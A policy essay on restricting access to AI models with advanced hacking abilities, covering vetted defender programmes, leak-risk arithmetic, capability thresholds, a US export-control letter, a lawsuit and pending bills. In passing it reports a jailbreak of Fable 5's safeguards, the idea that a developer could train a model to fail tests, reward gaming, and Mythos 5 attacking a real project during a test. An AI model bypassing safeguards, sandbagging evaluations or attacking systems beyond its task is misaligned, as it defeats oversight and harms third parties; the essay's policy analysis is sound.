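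Logging lets a developer notice unusual use and work out afterwards what an intruder asked for, but storing defenders' conversations also creates a risk. To reduce that risk, Anthropic has introduced a system for businesses that combines automated monitoring with zero data retention, according to *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026). If the monitoring misses an attack, investigators presumably have much less to examine because nobody has kept the conversation.

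A secure environment is a closed set of computers, run by the developer or a trusted host, where defenders can use the model but can't freely export its output or connect it to other systems. This makes theft and misuse harder. It suits a software maker that can bring in a copy of its code, but is awkward for a security team that needs the model to watch a live network. The team also has to trust the host with its data.

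Some defenders will prefer open-weight models for these reasons, even if the models are several months behind. AISI notes that defenders can run such a model privately, adapt it to their own systems and keep using it for as long as they like. Z.ai is also trying to attract defenders. It reports that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws and offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. If American developers make their controls too burdensome, they may lose the users they want to help, along with the chance to monitor how those users work.

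### Adding members without adding as much risk

Every new member of a programme adds people who could leak access, by mistake or on purpose. Suppose each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 39% with 5,000 people and about 86% with 20,000. Lindner is therefore right that anyone running a large programme should expect leaks.

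The expected harm depends on more than the number of people, however. It is roughly

*N* × *q* × *d* × *g*,

where *N* is the number of people with access, *q* is each person's chance of causing a leak, *d* is the number of days before the developer stops it, and *g* is the extra harm attackers can do each day with this model compared with the ones they already have. A programme that grows from 5,000 people to 20,000 can keep the expected harm constant by stopping leaks in three and a half days instead of 14. The April group kept its access for at least 14.

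The last factor, *g*, shrinks as open-weight models catch up. Once anyone can download a model nearly as good as Mythos Preview, a leak of Mythos Preview adds little to what attackers already have, while a hospital that gains access benefits more than before because it faces better-equipped attackers. A developer should therefore start with a few members and admit others faster as competing models get closer to its own, without waiting for them to catch up. Anthropic did something similar when it opened its three verification tiers in October, some weeks after GLM-5.3 became available to download, though those tiers also include newer models for which *g* is larger.

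New members vary widely in how much they add to defense. Adding a second browser maker may protect hundreds of millions of people, while adding a fifth security firm that serves the same banks as the first four may protect hardly anyone new. Water companies that no current member serves may be more valuable to add than their size suggests.

### What a temporary restriction can buy

Just Security wrote in May that restricting Mythos "only buys time", which is true but doesn't specify how much time or against whom. Suppose 100 criminal gangs would use a model as soon as they could download it, and a restriction delays them by five months, preventing 500 gang-months of use. If one gang gets access through a contractor for two weeks, the restriction still prevents all but half a gang-month of that use. If somebody steals the model's parameters after one month and posts them online, the restriction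 prevents only 100 gang-months.

A developer should accept much more inconvenience to protect a model's parameters than to prevent unauthorised logins. It can tolerate occasional account misuse if it finds and closes the misused accounts quickly, but it can't tolerate even one public copy of the parameters.

The calculation also assumes that the gangs have nothing comparable in the meantime. After 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, attackers could reach Mythos-level abilities if they got past its safeguards, so from then on the delay depended on those safeguards as well as on vetting. The delay may have given no protection against a foreign intelligence agency with its own model or a spy at a vendor.

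Five months is still useful to defenders who face ordinary criminals if they can repair their software quickly or, like some plant operators, put temporary protection in place.

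## Whether the law can define a capability threshold

A temporary restriction needs a rule for which models it covers and when it ends. Anthropic set its own rule for Mythos Preview. In June the US government tried a voluntary classified test for developers and a compulsory letter to a single company. Developers could not predict the result of the test, and the letter cut off nearly every defender for two weeks. A legal threshold is probably better suited to the narrower task of deciding which models officials should examine.

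### What a threshold has to do

A good threshold lets a developer know in advance whether it applies, covers dangerous models but not harmless ones, is hard to evade, and still works after the technology changes. US encryption export rules met the first criterion well. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that the government published key lengths for encryption, so companies could work out their obligations even though it kept its assessment methods secret.

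A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. A 56-bit key, long the dividing line for common ciphers, has 2⁵⁶ possible values, or about 72 quadrillion. An engineer can count the bits before a product ships, and the count determines how long it takes a given computer to try every key. But faster computers shortened that time, so the 56-bit threshold became outdated.

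Nobody has a comparable unit for hacking ability. The table lists what lawmakers could use instead.

| Basis of the threshold | When a developer knows the result | How well it tracks danger | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Loosely | Better algorithms, or training that the count leaves out |
| Perplexity | During training | Loosely | More training of other kinds |
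| Test scores | After most of the training | Fairly well, for the abilities tested | Training a model to do badly on the test |
| Expert judgement | When the experts decide | As well as the experts can | Lobbying |
| User or use | When a customer applies | As well as the vetting does | Stolen accounts and false claims |

### Counting training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. De Mooy notes that the previous federal threshold was 10²⁶ operations and that the EU AI Act uses 10²⁵. A developer knows its model's training compute before training starts and cannot easily hide the expensive hardware that training needs.

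*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argued for using compute only as a first filter. A model above the threshold would require notification and further scrutiny, such as evaluations, and the results would help determine which safeguards it needed. Since then, compute has become less reliable even as a filter.

Most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The disclosure doesn't establish whether Mythos Preview was above or below 10²⁶, but a threshold set there would have missed most of a leading developer's models in the year when hacking by AI became a national security problem.

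Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on this threshold alone had already left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, but since June it has proposed 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible than one that would mainly burden competitors.

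Lowering the line only buys time. Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how the cost of training a model to a given performance falls, which lets more developers reach it. Suppose that better algorithms divide the operations needed for some hacking ability by *e* each year. A threshold ten times lower then keeps covering that ability for an additional

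log 10 / log *e* years.

If *e* is 3, that is about two years. An ability that needs 3 × 10²⁶ operations today would need fewer than 10²⁶ after one year and fewer than 10²⁵ after about three.

The count also leaves out a growing share of what makes a model capable. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, when officials drafted the EU AI Act, 90–99% of training compute went to pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also rely on distillation, artificial training data and later training in reasoning, which existing rules often don't count. A developer could therefore make a model much better at hacking and stay below the threshold without even trying to evade it.

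### Perplexity

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wants developers to agree on limits to how capable their models may become until monitoring improves. A law on access could use the same measure, although the proposal does not address who gets access.

Perplexity describes how well a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. If the model gave probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually came next, its loss is

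*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*,

and its perplexity is e^*L*. Lower is better for both. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token. GPT-4 had about 0.91, or 40%. Pachocki writes that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged as losses fell below 0.8, or above roughly 45%.

Unlike compute, perplexity reflects better algorithms as well as bigger computers, at least in pretraining. For that reason, a METR employee, speaking personally, called it "directionally much better than just compute", according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports that Pachocki concedes that developers measure perplexity on different data and that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves a model without lowering its perplexity.

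Kaplan's criticism focuses on what happens after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for doing tasks well, which can make it much more capable while the loss stays the same. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on an index of general capability that Anthropic uses internally.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
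|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Radar Digital cautions that the companies measure loss on different data and that the capability tests used different settings. The difference in data doesn't affect this comparison, since all four models come from OpenAI, and the difference in settings would have to have a large effect on the scores to reverse it.

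Kaplan also argues that developers could easily game the measure, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximise a score instead of doing what users want. In place of the measure, Kaplan would combine tests of the finished model with checks on whether it can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors working inside the company.

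A limit on pretraining loss would be even less suitable for a law on access, because it would treat GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber alike. They share the same underlying model, but the Cyber version refuses far fewer attack requests.

### Test scores, judgement and users

A hacking test measures the ability that worries officials, but the result depends on how they run it. In one of the UK AI Security Institute's exercises, for example, a text limit held GPT-5.5 back. A government that tests with too few resources will therefore fail to restrict some models that a patient attacker could use.

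Officials also have to decide whether to test with safeguards on. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so a threshold based on tests without safeguards would cover both, while one based on tests with safeguards might cover only Mythos 5. Testing without safeguards makes sense for rules on protecting the parameters from theft, because a thief could remove the safeguards. For rules on public access, officials need to know what an ordinary customer could get the model to do, including by trying jailbreaks.

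A fixed score also becomes outdated. If officials had set the threshold at Mythos Preview's CyberGym score, the rule would still have restricted American models in September, when anyone could download GLM-5.3, which scored slightly higher. Officials could instead restrict a model only while it beats the best downloadable model by a set margin. Restrictions would then end roughly when they stopped keeping capabilities from attackers. The timing would depend partly on releases by Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but those releases already limit how long American restrictions are effective.

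Experts can consider dangers that no test covers, such as an unusual way of combining several modest abilities, but a developer can't predict their judgement and may struggle to dispute it. Rules based on who is using a model, or for what, fit reserved access best, because an attacker and a defender may ask for the same exploit. Models would still need to be measured under these rules, because unless the law makes everyone prove their identity to use any chatbot, it has to state which models are limited to vetted users.

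### The classified benchmark

Section 3(a) of Executive Order 14409 combines a test with expert judgement. As published in the Federal Register, it directs several agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of AI models and to set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA then decides whether a model meets that threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the head of CISA and the president's science adviser. The threshold covers only cyber abilities, so it would exclude a model that was dangerous solely for its knowledge of weapons, though the rules on Restricted Data might still apply to that model.

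The agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, developers may not know beforehand whether a model meets the threshold, and the public cannot comment on the criteria, though it usually can on a federal standard. The firm also thinks foreign developers may hesitate to hand their models to an American intelligence agency.

Section 3(c), the bar on compulsory licensing, protects developers less than it seems to. It applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. Ropes & Gray adds that companies can come to feel they have to follow a voluntary scheme once most of their competitors take part.

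The framework that the White House finished in August stayed secret as well, as CBS News reported in September.

### Secret tests and published criteria

There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. If developers knew the exact tasks, the tasks could end up in training data, and a model might score well without having the general ability. A developer that wanted to avoid review could also train a model to fail the tests. The NSA's tests may use secret hacking techniques or unrepaired security flaws, and publishing those would help attackers directly.

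Most of these reasons don't apply to the threshold itself. The government could announce that the threshold covers any model that can, without human help, turn a previously unknown flaw in a major browser into full control of a computer. It could keep the particular flaws it uses for testing secret. Attackers would learn little, since CAISI, Anthropic and the UK institute already publish results on tasks of this kind. A broad category also wouldn't reveal much about any particular system, though officials might worry that publishing it would show which attacks they can't stop.

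De Mooy accepts that the government should review powerful models before release and keep some technical details classified, but argues that a developer should be able to predict, before training ends, whether its model will face review. De Mooy would pair a public screen, based on compute or capability, with classified testing. Officials would have to give written reasons, and a developer could appeal to another authority. Once the review period ended, the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power to stop it.

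The risk of that last rule is that an understaffed agency might miss its deadline for a dangerous model. But the government can still act in an emergency, and without a deadline officials could extend a voluntary 30-day review for as long as they liked.

Defenders need published criteria too. A hospital that plans to rely on a new model needs to know whether officials might restrict it. De Mooy reports that, within days of the order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. CAISI has since published assessments of Chinese models. These help a hospital judge its attackers, but not the American tools it might buy.

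### The letter of 12 June

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power that the order had not changed. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence for a stated activity. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce regularly sends such letters to American chip companies about particular Chinese customers. The department keeps the letters private and often follows them with broader public rules.

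The Commerce Department's export control on advanced AI models was far broader. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, because American export law can treat showing technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export.

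The reported cause was a jailbreak. An American company had told senior officials that researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use its unrestricted abilities, such as finding zero-days and writing exploits. Anthropic described the problem as narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic also said other models had the same weakness, according to Just Security. Outsiders can't settle the dispute because the government published neither the letter nor its evidence.

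Anthropic said it had no technical way to block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, including defenders with only American staff. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. A nationality check at login would not have been enough for a defender with foreign staff, because internal tools might also pass a foreign employee's request to either model. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for every such tool.

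On 26 June a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter gave no exemption for Fable 5. For the next four days, the export rule in effect limited release to defenders. Approved organisations could use Mythos 5, while the public could not use even Fable 5, which had more safeguards.

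Commerce ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. De Mooy says the shutdown lasted 19 days.

If the jailbreak was as serious as officials feared, a quick suspension of Fable 5 was defensible. Suspending Mythos 5 is harder to justify for that reason, since its users were already vetted and had no need to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Nationality is also a poor guide to danger, since the letter restricted a Canadian engineer protecting a hospital but not an American criminal. Commerce later showed that it could exempt defenders fairly quickly, though the exemption took two weeks and outsiders never saw the criteria.

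### The two legal grounds

Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. This power suits new dangers because Commerce can act by informing a single company before it has written a general rule. But Congress tied these controls to technologies identified through an interagency process that includes public comment. If AI models had not been identified this way, a challenger could argue that Commerce had skipped a step its authority requires.

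The other ground is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the detailed rules under that law. It lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military intelligence service in a country of concern, such as China or Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities provide a factual basis for this concern, but it knows of no precedent for using the section to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. The section would be a much stronger basis for requiring a licence for a Chinese intelligence contractor than for a Canadian developer of legal software.

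Both grounds hold only if the export rules cover what the letter controls, and if what Anthropic does for its customers counts as exporting it.

### Whether a model is "technology"

ECRA defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of a product, software or other technology. A blueprint for a missile engine clearly qualifies. The government could argue that exploits are software, and that a model that writes them contains the information needed to develop them.

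The difficulty is the word "necessary", or "required" in the EAR. People wrote exploits long before Mythos, so an exploit seldom requires the model. According to Mayer Brown, the letter did not identify any item for which the models were necessary. The EAR definition of technology mentions "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, well before AI models of this kind existed.

The earlier AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, took a safer approach by controlling model weights, the trained parameters that someone can copy and carry away. Mayer Brown writes that the June letter would be the first time Commerce had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Weights are the easier case because copying them to a server in another country looks much more like exporting a product than answering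 a question does.

Commerce could also have used narrower existing language. Since 2022 the EAR have controlled some technology for developing "intrusion software", a category that includes certain hacking tools, but they exempt information exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. The exemption depends on how the information is used, so it needs no list of trusted partners. Under a similar rule for AI, a foreign maintainer could receive an exploit that proves a flaw in their own software. The developer would still have to decide whether to believe someone who claimed to be a maintainer.

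### Whether remote access is an export

Fable's customers send text to Anthropic's servers and get text back, without receiving the model itself. Mayer Brown describes three Commerce advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies have long relied on and which are still on Commerce's website. In these opinions, Commerce concluded that letting a foreigner use software on a remote server is not an export, as long as the provider transfers no technology or source code.

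On that reading, a Canadian who asks Fable 5 to improve a letter exports nothing. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access to controlled items, which suggests that its sponsors think the department lacks that power now. But Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm a power that an agency already claims, so the bill doesn't settle the question. An agency can also change its opinion, though companies that relied on the old one can reasonably expect an explanation.

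The government has a better argument about the model's answers. If Mythos 5 sends a foreign user a working exploit, information with military value has crossed a border, even though the model has not. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce may have been trying to control dangerous output like this without claiming authority over AI models generally. That theory fits the older opinions more easily, but it would justify controlling exploits, not every conversation. A developer could comply by using good classifiers and vetting, which is close to what Anthropic was already doing, so the dispute would be about whether the classifiers worked.

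### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. The company had used Fable 5, and members of its development team worked in Canada. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that Legion asked the court to set the directive aside and planned to seek a preliminary order blocking its enforcement. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, feared that the government could do the same to another developer, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

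ECRA exempts Commerce's export decisions from the law under which courts ordinarily review federal agencies, so Legion's most promising argument in its suit was that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers. Commerce withdrew the directive a week after Legion sued, which gave Legion most of what it wanted and made a ruling less likely. A court can still hear such a case if the government seems likely to repeat its conduct, but no court appears to have ruled on whether the directive was lawful.

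Commerce can therefore send another letter like it, and the developer who receives it won't know whether a court would uphold it. Mayer Brown suggests a more predictable method. Once Commerce identifies the technical features of concern, it could publish them in 0Y521, a category of the export rules for newly controlled items. Developers would then all face the same threshold, and Commerce could include an exemption for defenders from the start.

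### The bills in Congress

Congress could settle the question of authority by passing a law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The comparison describes no exemption for defenders in any of them, so a lot would depend on what counts as releasing a model.

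Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. If giving a model to 50 vetted companies counts as a release, Anthropic would have needed approval to start Project Glasswing. If it doesn't, Anthropic could have started it without approval, and the regulator would have had no say over the companies that received the most dangerous version. Lawmakers could avoid both results by allowing a faster, limited approval for defensive use.

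Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Vetted access would probably count as external use, so defenders would have to wait for the test. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That seems fair to the people harmed, given that Mythos 5 attacked a real software project in a test, but it could also make developers reluctant to serve penetration testers. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, far longer than the lead that reserved access has given defenders so far.

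Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The original version, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced, would let the Commerce Secretary "suspend or restrict" a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The word "restrict" could allow an order that stops public access but lets vetted defenders keep using the model. The power also covers a developer's internal use, so an order could stop the developer from using the model to find flaws for others.

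Other bills would unintentionally treat defenders differently. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If the operator offers a system to others, the system must also have earned at least $500 million the year before. A new model for a few vetted defenders would have no earlier revenue, so the bill would probably not cover it in its first months, when it would be furthest ahead of attackers' models. The bill also excludes incidents in red-teaming and other structured testing, although the Hugging Face break-in that prompted the bill began in such a test.

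Senator Mark Warner has proposed a separate SAFE AI Act that would prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls. Researchers use such software to find jailbreaks before attackers do, so this proposal needs an exemption for authorised testing more obviously than the others. The broader Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, includes the ability to enter secured systems without authorisation in its definition of superintelligence. Current models can already do that, so whether the ban would apply to them depends on how many of the other criteria a model must meet.

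None of these proposals is law. Democrats will control Congress from January, but the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) expects them to have difficulty passing legislation, partly because Trump resists measures that might slow the industry. In September, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord that relies mainly on voluntary measures, such as safety audits.

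### The European rule

The EU AI Act already sets a binding threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. A developer can present evidence that its model does not, and the European Commission can designate a model trained with less compute on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. The Act therefore uses compute as a screen, as *Training Compute Thresholds* recommended.

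The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It does not reserve the strongest capabilities for anyone or stop developers from limiting them to vetted customers. Defenders have less need for an exemption from a law that requires safeguards than from one that forbids release.

The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A defence ministry's own tool could qualify, but one used by the security team of a civilian hospital or power company would not. A Danish power company can therefore use Mythos under the Act's rules for civilian systems, but only if Anthropic approves it and the US government does not send another letter.
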